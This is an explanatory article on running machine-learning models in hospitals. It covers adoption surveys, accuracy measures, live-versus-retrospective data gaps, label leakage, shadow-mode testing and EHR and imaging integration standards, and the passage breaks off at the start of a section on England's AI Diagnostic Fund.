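# Running machine learning in hospitals: data, integration, monitoring and the record of deployments

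## What does it take to run a machine-learning model in a hospital?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting model takes a patient's data and returns a number, a label or a piece of text. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients may soon deteriorate, look for disease on scans, draft notes, and handle office work such as billing. Developers can train a model once, on old records, but keeping it useful on a ward takes ongoing work, most of which involves the hospital's records software, staff, suppliers and regulators.

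Risk scores run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main software for patient data, orders and notes. A typical score estimates how likely an inpatient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), fall, or be readmitted soon after discharge. Image-reading software marks suspected findings on X-rays, CT scans or mammograms, or moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list. This software depends on the PACS, which stores the images, and the RIS, which manages radiology requests, worklists and reports. The most common language-model tool, ambient documentation, turns a recording of a consultation into a draft note. Others write discharge summaries or replies to patients' messages.

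In the newest national survey, 81% of US hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) draws on answers from 2,203 hospitals and reports that 77% used generative tools and 69% used predictive tools. The most common uses were ambient documentation (73%) and predicting the course or risks of inpatients (70%), while 55% of hospitals had software to help interpret images. The predictive figure covers more than machine learning, because the survey's category includes older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which grades how ill an intensive-care patient is. One well-informed employee answered for each hospital, and a "yes" could mean that a tool runs on every ward or on only one.

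Generative AI tools spread quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative tools integrated with the EHR in 2024. The comparable share in 2025 was 61%, nearly double. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of physicians used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries.

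The trend for predictive tools is harder to interpret. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals used EHR-integrated predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024, while the 2025 survey puts the figure at 57%. Use probably did not fall. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, which lowers the 2025 figure.

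Access to predictive AI is uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 90% among customers of the leading EHR vendor and 50% among all other hospitals. Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% had models from their EHR vendor, 68% had models from another company and 55% had built some themselves (respondents could choose more than one source). Outside companies were the most common source of generative tools, at 85%.

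### The path of one prediction

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient on a surgical ward, whose breathing has quickened, will be transferred to intensive care within a day. A nurse counts 26 breaths a minute and types the number into the EHR. On a busy shift, the nurse may enter the number an hour late, or may skip the count and enter 16 out of habit. The EHR stores the value with a code and a time. If this ward's form uses a different code from the one the developers expected, the value never reaches the model.

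Every few minutes, a scheduled job gathers the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age and current drugs as inputs for the model. The job may crash without anyone noticing, or it may prepare the data differently from the code that prepared the training data. Rajagopal, Ayanian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Operations in Health Care*, found such a mismatch in their own model, which predicted hospital admission for emergency patients. They had to trace it back through the data pipelines to the one step that caused it.

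The model now computes a score, such as a 12% risk. It gives an equally precise number for a kind of patient who never appeared in its training data. The software compares the score with the alert threshold, the value above which it notifies staff. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but produces more false alerts. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software sends a message to a phone, a pager or a column on the EHR screen, where it may reach a nurse who has just gone off shift. Whoever sees the message decides how to respond, and may do nothing because a doctor is already at the bedside or because the message suggests no action.

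Computing the score is one of seven steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work about 70% of the time, and a better model would improve only the scoring step. Image-reading software follows much the same path, with a scanner in place of the nurse and the PACS in place of the EHR.

### Measures of accuracy

The table below uses invented numbers. A tool scored 1,000 inpatients, and 50 of them deteriorated within a day.

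| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Ward staff experience these measures only indirectly, through the alert burden, here 135 alerts, and the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. The PPV here is only 40 of 135, or 30%, because the patients who stay well outnumber the others by 19 to 1. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%.

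All of these figures change when the hospital moves the threshold, but the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) stays the same, which is one reason developers like to report it. Pairing each of the 50 patients who deteriorated with each of the 950 who did not gives 47,500 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The tool in the table might well have an AUROC of 0.93, and a tool with an AUROC that high can still produce mostly false alerts on a ward.

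AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should deteriorate. Doubling every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the harm by comparing a well-calibrated model that has an AUROC of 0.78 with one that has an AUROC of 0.9 but adds ten percentage points to the risk of every low-risk patient. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the second model would lead them to treat a patient whose true risk is 0.1%, because it predicts 10.1%.

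### Machine-learning operations

MLOps (machine-learning operations) is the set of practices for releasing, running, monitoring, updating and retiring models in production. It grew out of DevOps, the equivalent for ordinary software, and adds automatic data checks, continuous performance monitoring and sometimes automatic retraining. *Medical machine learning operations*, a 2025 article on radiology, lists the uses that made MLOps common outside medicine, including detecting card fraud, recommending products and forecasting how many delivery workers a firm will need.

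An online shop is an easy place to run a machine-learning model. The shop can see within seconds whether a customer clicked on a recommendation, and it gets millions of these results a day. It owns the code and can release a new version the same afternoon. If the model is wrong, the shop only loses a sale.

A hospital has far less data to learn from, because the outcomes it cares about are rare. If the ward in the table saw its 1,000 patients in a month, it would have 50 deteriorations to estimate sensitivity from, and an estimate of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A real fall to 70% could be mistaken for chance. Rajagopal and colleagues had this problem when they installed their model in emergency departments of very different sizes. They had to vary the period over which they looked for drift (change after go-live that can alter a model's performance)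 according to the number of patients.

Labels, the recorded outcomes that staff check predictions against, also arrive late. In *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of four deployed clinical systems, acute-care outcomes were usually available within hours to days, but outcomes for diagnostic and imaging tools took weeks.

A hospital that bought its model usually cannot retrain it. The manufacturer may not be free to do so either, since regulators treat some of these tools as medical devices and control how they change. *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes Oravizio, a Finnish tool that predicts the risks of joint replacement surgery. Because of European device rules, its makers released it as a "locked" model, one that does not change after release. Locking keeps a tool's behaviour predictable,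 but the tool does not adapt as patients and clinical practice change. Li and colleagues point out that retraining also has risks, because a change in how staff record data can teach the model new errors, and a model can lose what it learned earlier.

Finally, a model's mistakes can harm patients. While a shop can try a new model on a tenth of its customers, a hospital has reason to start in shadow mode, running the model on live data without showing clinicians its output. Clinicians would see the scores only after the hospital had compared them with patients' actual outcomes.

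### How much of the cycle published systems cover

Reviewers of this field repeatedly find plenty of work on building and testing models, but little on running them. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine-learning operations for healthcare, described most studies as preliminary, limited to small datasets or confined to parts of a health system. A year later, Rajagopal and colleagues reviewed 148 articles and noted that many were statistical assessments, retrospective evaluations or simulations. They found few studies of live implementations of automatic retraining.

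Li and colleagues graded the maturity of MLOps systems in healthcare. They screened 1,268 papers and kept 19 that described such a system, either as a proof of concept or in real use. They rated a system's maturity as low if it had neither continuous monitoring nor continual learning (retraining when performance worsens), partial if it had monitoring but engineers scheduled the retraining by hand, and full if it had both continuous monitoring and continual learning. They rated five systems low, one partial and 13 full.

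Grading 13 of 19 systems "fully mature" makes the field look more advanced than it is, because the grade depends only on monitoring and retraining. Four of the 13 have no recorded step for delivering the model to its users. Only eight of the 19 cover every step on the checklist, from extracting data to continual learning, and four of those eight took their data from existing databases rather than from a hospital's running systems. The other four include a prototype platform and a proof of concept for predicting the movements of hospital staff. They also include the most convincing case, a US tool for identifying epilepsy patients who might benefit from surgery, which ran in shadow mode for a year while the team compared its predictions with a specialist's. Oravizio, an actual medical device, gets the lowest grade because it is locked. The framework is useful as a list of parts, but a high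 grade is poor evidence that a system works in a hospital. The reviewers had to rely on what each paper described, and they treated any step a paper left out as not taken.

Saelmans and colleagues searched papers published from 2010 to the start of 2024 for prediction models already in clinical use and found 56, of which 35 ran inside the hospital's information system. Developers had tested 15 of the 56 (27%) on data from outside the development set and had checked calibration during development for 18 (32%). They had updated seven (13%) after the models went into use. Two hospital groups, one in Taiwan and one in Austria, produced about a quarter of all the models. Both had set up standing teams of clinicians, data scientists and hospital IT specialists early on, and the teams met often. That fits the path described above, where most of the steps lie outside the model, although two groups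 are too few to prove it.

Hospitals themselves give a more favorable account. In the 2024 survey, 79% of those using predictive AI told Chang and colleagues that they evaluated or monitored models after go-live, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Both accounts may be accurate, because a hospital that checks a purchased risk score once a year can truthfully answer yes but has little reason to publish a paper about it. The survey figures do not separate yearly checks from daily ones, though, and the difference matters for a model whose inputs can fail overnight.

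## Why do live hospital data differ from the data a model was trained on?

Developers usually train a model on a research copy of the hospital's records, and the hospital then runs it on the live EHR. The two sources can hold different data for the same patient on the same day. A model can therefore lose accuracy on its first day of use, before changes that build up over months have any effect.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes two routes for patient data at University of Michigan Health, which has more than 1,000 beds. In the first, a nightly job copied most EHR data into a reporting database, and a second job reshaped the data and loaded them into a research warehouse. Data took between a day and a week to reach the warehouse. This was too slow for a daily risk score, so the team built a second route that fetched current drugs, vital signs and ward locations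 within eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift.

One model estimates a patient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals, from 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. Researchers compared the inputs it received from live data with inputs obtained the way its training data were, for the same patients on the same days. They found that 77% of the inputs differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

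### Late entries, corrections and timestamps

A research extract holds the settled version of a record, while a live model gets only what staff have entered so far. At Michigan, a drug's start and end dates changed with the treatment plan, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The code that classes a patient as an inpatient could also change during the stay. The team had used that code to select patients for training, but had to use the hospital census to find them once the model went live. Most corrections arrive within 30 days of discharge.

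Some inputs do not exist yet when the model needs them. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, wanted to run an existing model before surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), but one of its inputs was the procedure code, which only became available after the operation.

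Timestamps are another source of error because they often record when someone charted an event rather than when it happened. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 08:00 and types it in at 10:30. If the EHR stamps the reading 10:30, the training data place it two and a half hours too late. If the nurse back-dates it to 08:00, the training data show a reading at 08:00 that would not have been available to a live model until 10:30.

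Each laboratory result has several timestamps, and using the wrong one gives a model information from the future. Suppose a model scores every inpatient on the hour using the latest lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). A hypothetical patient's lactate is a normal 1.4 mmol/L in the morning and a dangerously high 4.8 in the afternoon. The research extract files the afternoon result under the time of the blood draw, so a model trained on that extract can see the 4.8 before the lab has reported it.

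| Time | Event | Latest lactate in the research extract | Latest lactate in the live EHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | Nurse draws blood | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 14:00 | Model scores the patient | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 14:35 | Laboratory files the result | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 15:00 | Model scores the patient again | 4.8 | 4.8 |

To build a training example for 14:00, the developer queries the extract for the latest lactate before 14:00 and gets 4.8. The model returns a risk of 30%, above an alert threshold of 15%, and the developer counts this as a correct warning at 14:00. On the ward at 14:00, the model has only the earlier result of 1.4 and returns a risk of 8%. The alert goes out at 15:00, 25 minutes after the doctor could first read the new result. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, the tool flagged 40 of the 50 who deteriorated. If ten of those flags had depended on results that were not yet available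 on the ward, sensitivity would drop from 80% in testing to 60% at the bedside.

Selecting results by the time the EHR stored them, here 14:35, removes the error. Some developers leave a wider margin. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, a 2026 study in intensive care, left out all such results from the current hour and the hour before, because the laboratory might not have returned them yet.

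### Inputs that give away the answer

The late lactate is a mild case of *label leakage*. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism-screening models, defines this as using inputs that derive or follow from the outcome.

Billing codes are a much worse case. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital using only diagnosis codes from the same admission, which hospitals finalise after discharge. The data covered 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, and the models reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, better than published models that also used the rest of the record. Brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. One model also gave weight to a scratched cornea, possibly because doctors record minor injuries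 only when a patient is stable.

The team then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the same public database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something within a single admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's codes as inputs, even though the documentation for both databases warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data are no better, but they could not check.

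Leaks can also come from the way developers cut up the data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a sepsis model whose training data run up to the onset of sepsis for patients who developed it, but cover the whole stay for patients who did not. Coming off a ventilator then looks like evidence against sepsis because it tends to happen near discharge. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* (2024) reports that models that use codes for earlier suicide attempts are also prone to leakage, because several codes may refer to one attempt. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found many kidney-disease models whose inputs included the blood tests that doctors use to define the disease.

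Another kind of leak persists after a model goes live. An order for antibiotics appears in the live EHR immediately, but a doctor usually places it because they already suspect an infection. Such orders were among the inputs to the first sepsis model from the EHR vendor Epic. A model that relies on them might perform as well live as it did in testing and still give the doctor no new information. Lasko and colleagues raise the same concern about a fever or fast pulse recorded when sepsis is already obvious at the bedside but nobody has formally labelled it. Comparing retrospective and live AUROC cannot expose this problem, because the leak raises both.

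### Codes, units and file formats

Someone has to match every input in the training data to its counterpart in the live feed. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals can both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still assign different codes to equivalent tests. Units also vary, sometimes within one dataset, and are sometimes mislabelled. A normal level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is about 1 milligram per decilitre, the unit US laboratories report, or about 88 micromoles per litre, the unit common in Europe. A model trained on the US unit but given values in the European one will treat a healthy patient as having severe kidney failure. Drug names also vary, so acetaminophen in one list may appear as Tylenol in another.

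Mismatches can arise inside a single hospital. At Michigan, the EHR sent the same ward locations down both routes, but each route converted them into different codes. Careful matching reduces such differences but doesn't eliminate them. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, a 2025 study, the distributions of some inputs still shifted when the model moved to the live EHR.

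Models that read images can also fail on live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in testing. On images of 523 kidneys from new clinic visits, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team added age and side as inputs, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51.

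The file format caused most of the problem. The training images were JPEG files, which compress a picture by discarding fine detail, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.84. Specificity was still only 26%, compared with 69% in the original test. After the team retrained the model with the new images included, specificity reached 52% on a later set of patients.

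### Missing values and silent feed failures

Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. In a research extract, a missing lactate result therefore often means nobody was worried, and a model can learn to treat the gap as reassuring. In a live feed, the same gap might mean the result is not back yet, the ward records it somewhere else, or the feed is broken.

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 models at Stanford Health Care that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. The models performed better when more of their inputs were available, and the number available differed between the research data and the live EHR.

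Many models need a value for every input, so the software fills gaps with a default such as the average. If the laboratory adopts a new test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and gives it a new code, software that still looks up the old code will get no result and use the default troponin for every patient. The model will still produce a plausible score for each patient, including those having heart attacks, and no error message will appear. Failures can be even harder to notice with yes-or-no inputs like Michigan's, because a missing drug record looks the same as a drug the patient never took.

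At Michigan, a fault in the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some of the data from mid-December 2020 until February 2021. Over the whole study, the live pipeline failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Ötles and colleagues later found 46 hospital stays in which the live and retrospective risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at least 0.5. In 41 of them, the pipeline had been down for many of the patient's days in hospital. These failures were visible because the model produced no scores on those days. They would be harder to detect in a model that replaces missing data with default values, because it would still produce scores.

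### How large is the gap?

The four teams behind most of the examples above reported AUROCs for both settings, but only one isolated the effect of the data route.

| Study | What the model predicts | Retrospective AUROC | Live AUROC | Same model? | Same patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ötles and colleagues | *C. difficile* infection | 0.783 | 0.767 | Yes | Yes |
| Corbin and colleagues | Abnormal blood tests (12 models) | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.85 | Yes | No |
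| Wingert and colleagues | Death after surgery | 0.925 | 0.87 | No | No |
| Kwong and colleagues | Obstructed kidneys | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes | No |

Ötles and colleagues ran their model live for almost a year, from July 2020 to June 2021, on 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which involved the infection. They then pulled the same stays from the research warehouse and scored them again, so that only the data route differed. They also had a retrospective AUROC of 0.778 for the year before. This let them split the total fall into a part due to time and a part due to the route:

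0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The change of year, which included the pandemic, slightly improved the model's ranking of patients, but the live data route worsened it by more. Neither the total fall nor the part due to the route was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the total fall ran from −0.033 to 0.056. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, nearly all because of the change of year rather than the data route.

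The Michigan team also tested which live inputs lowered the model's performance. Using data from the first half of the live period, they replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing the patients' medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group made nearly as much difference.

At Stanford, all 12 models had a lower AUROC during five weeks of live running in early 2023 than in retrospective tests on orders from 2015 to 2021. The falls ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium. They combine the effects of the data route and the passage of time, which Corbin and colleagues could not separate. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all 12 models, although the models share many patients and so are not 12 independent tests.

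The UCLA figures show much worse performance after going live, but they compare two different models. The original had 58 inputs, and the live version, which ran from May 2021 to December 2023, had 32 because the real-time database had limited capacity and some inputs were unavailable or unreliable before surgery. The live version also covered only inpatients at the larger of two hospitals, whereas the original test included outpatients, who rarely die after surgery and are easy to rank as low risk. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the fall to these differences. The fall still indicates how much performance was given up to run a model before surgery at all, since the 58-input version could not have done so.

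The results suggest that even with a carefully built pipeline, a model loses a few hundredths of AUROC on live data, and that one unnoticed mismatch can make it worthless. All four teams worked at academic centres and examined their own data closely, so a hospital with fewer engineers may well see a larger drop.

### Narrowing the gap

The most thorough remedy is to keep time-stamped snapshots, so that developers can rebuild what the database held at any past moment. Ötles and colleagues note that Netflix built such a system for its models but that EHRs lack one. If a hospital has no snapshots, Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use only data that the EHR had already stored at the time of the prediction. They warn against shortcuts such as the "present on admission" flag on a diagnosis, because coders add it after assigning the diagnosis codes. They also want each paper to state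 when every type of input becomes available.

Developers can also choose inputs that are less likely to change. The Michigan team switched from drug orders to records of drugs given, because doctors often cancel or change orders. These records are more reliable, but they appear later than orders.

Using the same code for training and live use prevents the kind of mismatch that affected Michigan's ward locations. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model that collects data on the day's clinic patients at 06:00 every morning and processes them with the same feature-engineering logic (the steps that turn raw records into model inputs) as in training. Shared code cannot supply a result that has not arrived, so developers still need to account for when each result becomes available.

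Input checks catch many of the remaining faults. A range check would reject a creatinine of 88 milligrams per decilitre, and a daily count of missing values would show that troponin results had suddenly gone missing. Stanford's software tracks the distributions of inputs, predictions and outcomes on a dashboard. Corbin and colleagues also suggest that a model give no score when the number of missing inputs exceeds a set limit.

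### What shadow mode can and cannot reveal

Shadow mode, in which a model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its scores, tests the whole pipeline at once. Because nobody can act on the scores, they cannot change the outcomes that the team later checks them against. The live figures from Michigan, Stanford and Toronto all come from shadow runs. At UCLA, the predictions could have affected the outcomes behind the live figures, because clinicians could see a list of high-risk patients from March 2022.

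A shadow run shows whether inputs arrive on time, how often they are missing and how long the model takes to respond. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) adds local accuracy, performance in subgroups of patients and the expected number of alerts to this list. Corbin and colleagues point out that a shadow run can also reveal a badly chosen training population, for example when developers excluded patients for reasons nobody could have known when the model made its prediction. Stanford's five-week run used less than $300 of cloud services, not counting the staff who built and maintained the system.

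A run should last longer when the outcome is rarer. Stanford could learn a lot in five weeks because abnormal blood tests are common, but Michigan had only 188 infections in a year, or about 16 a month.

A shadow run cannot show whether clinicians will respond to an alert or whether their response will help the patient. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) makes the same point about claims that software saves pathologists time. A model can also be accurate in a shadow run because its alerts merely reflect what a doctor already suspects, and the team won't detect this unless it checks whether the alerts came before the doctor acted. A model that performs well in a shadow run can still fail later if the laboratory renames a code.

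It is hard to say how often hospitals use shadow mode. *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) describes it as a routine step at Duke after a model has passed its retrospective tests. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports that Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a model that predicts length of stay in shadow mode for six months and 1,052 admissions. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) reports that the system performed worse in a three-month run on 884 clinical notes than in retrospective tests, which the team attributed to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. These examples come from large centres that publish research, so the practice is probably less common elsewhere than they suggest.

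Reporting is inconsistent too. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. They list several names for the same kind of study, including "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation", which makes published examples harder to find. The *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* have covered shadow-mode studies since 2023, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, still found that methods vary and that no standard exists.

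*Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical explanation for the shortage. A researcher can finish a retrospective test with an existing dataset, but a shadow run requires the hospital's approval, a connection to its clinical systems and someone to maintain that connection until the study ends. The run may also reveal problems that the researcher would then have to fix.

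## Why does it take so long to connect a tool to hospital systems?

Most of the live models described so far ran at hospitals whose own engineers had built the link to the patient records. A hospital that buys a tool has to build that link with the supplier, which often takes longer than planned. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes an English programme that allowed about a month between signing contracts for chest-imaging software and using it on patients. In the three regional groups of hospitals that the researchers followed closely, this took two to six months, and the contracts were also four to ten months late.

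### Standards for moving data

Hospital software comes from many companies, and the oldest message format their products share is HL7 version 2, named after the standards body that publishes it. When a clerk admits a patient or a laboratory files a result, one system sends a short message to the others. Hospitals have used the format for more than three decades, and Cheng's *HL7 V2* describes it as the most widely used messaging standard in healthcare.

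HL7 version 2 messages carry admissions, transfers, orders, results, appointments and bills. A feed reports events as they happen, so a newly connected tool has no record of last month's blood tests unless someone loads the history separately. Hospitals can also define their own codes and add their own sections to a message. HL7 acknowledges in its *Introduction* to version 2.6 that the standard cannot be truly "plug and play" and that sites will most likely have to negotiate the details between themselves.

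FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a newer HL7 standard, lets a tool request data when it needs them. It divides the record into standard units, such as a patient, a drug order or a laboratory result. A tool can request just a patient's latest haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The hospital still decides which codes and patient identifiers go into each unit. Sconfienza (2026) warns in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* that two systems that both support FHIR can still fail to exchange usable data if no one has aligned these details first. The mismatched laboratory codes described in the previous section can therefore pass through a FHIR interface unchanged.

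HL7 publishes a third standard, *CDS Hooks* (CDS stands for clinical decision support), for putting advice in front of a doctor, which the other two don't do. When a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, the EHR calls an outside service, which returns "cards" containing information, a suggestion or a link. The service should respond within about half a second. If a tool needs six items from the record and each request takes 100 milliseconds, fetching them one after another takes 600 milliseconds, which is too long even before the model starts. The tool can instead request that the EHR send the data with the call, but the EHR may send only some of the items, or none.

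CDS Hooks can also miss deteriorating patients, because the EHR calls the tool only when someone is using the EHR. If a patient gets worse at 3 a.m. while the chart is closed, the EHR makes no call. To warn staff in that situation, a tool needs a continuous data feed and a way to reach a phone or pager.

Scans use their own format, DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which dates from 1985. A DICOM file holds the picture and labels (metadata) such as the body part, side and scanner settings. It does not hold the patient's blood tests or drug history, so an imaging tool would have to get those from the EHR. Sconfienza reports that the labels are often incomplete, especially for emergency scans and scans imported from other hospitals.

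Another set of specifications, from a group called Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, defines what each system should send, and to which other system, at each step of a radiology exam. Vendors often implement only part of these specifications or configure them differently. This produces a pipeline that Sconfienza calls "standards-compliant but functionally broken", and a hospital finds this out only by running test patients through every step.

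### Vendor-built and third-party models

A hospital can avoid much of this work by using a model from its EHR vendor. That model runs inside the record system and can read the vendor's database directly. A third-party tool gets only the data the hospital releases to it. Under the CDS Hooks standard, the hospital and the supplier negotiate a list of these data in their service agreement, and the hospital is supposed to release the minimum necessary. If the list omits something the model used in training, the supplier has to retrain the model or use a default value in its place.

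The built-in model can also calculate its scores in the background and have them ready when a doctor opens the chart. A third-party tool can do the same if it has a continuous data feed. Without one, it has to collect the data, run the model and return a score while the doctor waits.

Connecting a third-party tool usually costs more than connecting the EHR vendor's own model, because the vendor has already done most of the work for its models. HL7 notes that connecting separate products often takes extensive programming at each site, at considerable expense to both buyer and seller. Both kinds of model also have running costs.

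The EHR vendor also controls what appears on the screen. Under the CDS Hooks specification, the EHR "may" display a card, so a third-party supplier cannot guarantee whether or where its warning will appear.

Either choice makes the hospital dependent on outside companies. With a built-in model, it relies on the EHR vendor for fixes and explanations, and it would probably lose the model if it switched record systems. A third-party tool might survive the switch, but two companies have to keep their products working together, and an EHR upgrade can break the link. The supplier may also go bankrupt. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that one English hospital had to stop using its tool for this reason.

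The 2025 survey by Richwine and colleagues showed that many US hospitals use both kinds. Hospitals still need to check a built-in model locally, because each hospital has its own codes and forms and a model that is easy to connect may be inaccurate.

### An X-ray's route to the radiologist

*Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the English hospitals fitted AI into their chest-imaging services. The table below shows the path of one X-ray through a typical arrangement of this kind. Sconfienza lists some of the failures in the table, and others follow from how the systems connect.

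| Step | What should happen | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The RIS creates an order with the patient's identity and the type of exam | Two systems hold different identifiers for the patient, so the AI result cannot be matched to the record |
| Scan | The scanner sends the image to the PACS | The body part or another label is missing |
| Routing | A rule forwards eligible X-rays to the AI server | The rule skips an unlabelled X-ray or forwards the wrong image |
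| Analysis | The server returns a marked-up image and a priority | The server is overloaded or unreachable |
| Worklist | The RIS moves urgent X-rays up the list | The priority reaches the PACS but not the RIS, so the order of the list stays the same |
| Reading | The radiologist reads the X-ray and then checks the AI result | The result arrives late or sits in a separate portal that nobody opens |

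The rule that determines which scans go to the AI can be hard to write. Three of the ten English networks in the evaluation sent every chest scan, while others set a minimum age of 16, 18 or 40. Two limited the AI to non-urgent scans requested by GPs or outpatient clinics. Applying that limit requires knowing who requested each scan, and Ramsay and colleagues found that RIS and PACS data may lack this detail.

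How much a delay matters depends on how long images wait to be read. If X-rays wait three days for a radiologist, a result that takes ten minutes can still move an urgent one to the front of the queue. In an emergency department where a doctor looks at the image straight away, the same result would arrive too late to change the reading order.

### Security review and outages

An outside tool receives confidential data and may open a new route into the hospital's network. Security staff need to know where the data go, who can read them and how the supplier installs updates before they connect it. Suppliers to the English programme had to submit evidence on cybersecurity, data protection and compliance with medical-device rules before they could bid. Each hospital organisation then carried out its own review of data protection and patient safety.

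The interface itself provides some protection. Under CDS Hooks, the EHR can give a tool a temporary access key, which lasts five minutes in HL7's example. The tool can read only the data that the clinician using the EHR has permission to see.

A safety review may turn up problems that have little to do with hacking. At one English site, the imaging system did not control access for each person, so staff without training could have opened the AI results. The site decided to keep a formal training log for its imaging staff, but recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

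Staff also need a plan for when the tool stops working. HL7's *Coverage Requirements Discovery* warns that if an EHR requests advice from several outside services when a doctor signs an order, the doctor may not be able to continue until all of them respond. A hospital can set a time limit so that one broken service does not hold up prescriptions.

In the English programme, radiologists had to read each scan before looking at the AI result, so they could keep working through an outage. They would lose the prioritisation, and the main danger is that they might not notice. An urgent X-ray that the tool never analysed could sit in the queue looking the same as one classified as routine. Labelling unanalysed scans as such would prevent this confusion, and staff could then return to the order they used before they had the tool.

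### The English chest-imaging programme

In 2023, NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks. These are regional groups of NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) that work together on scans. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts. The fund was meant to speed up the reading of chest X-rays and CT scans, cut backlogs and help find lung cancer earlier.

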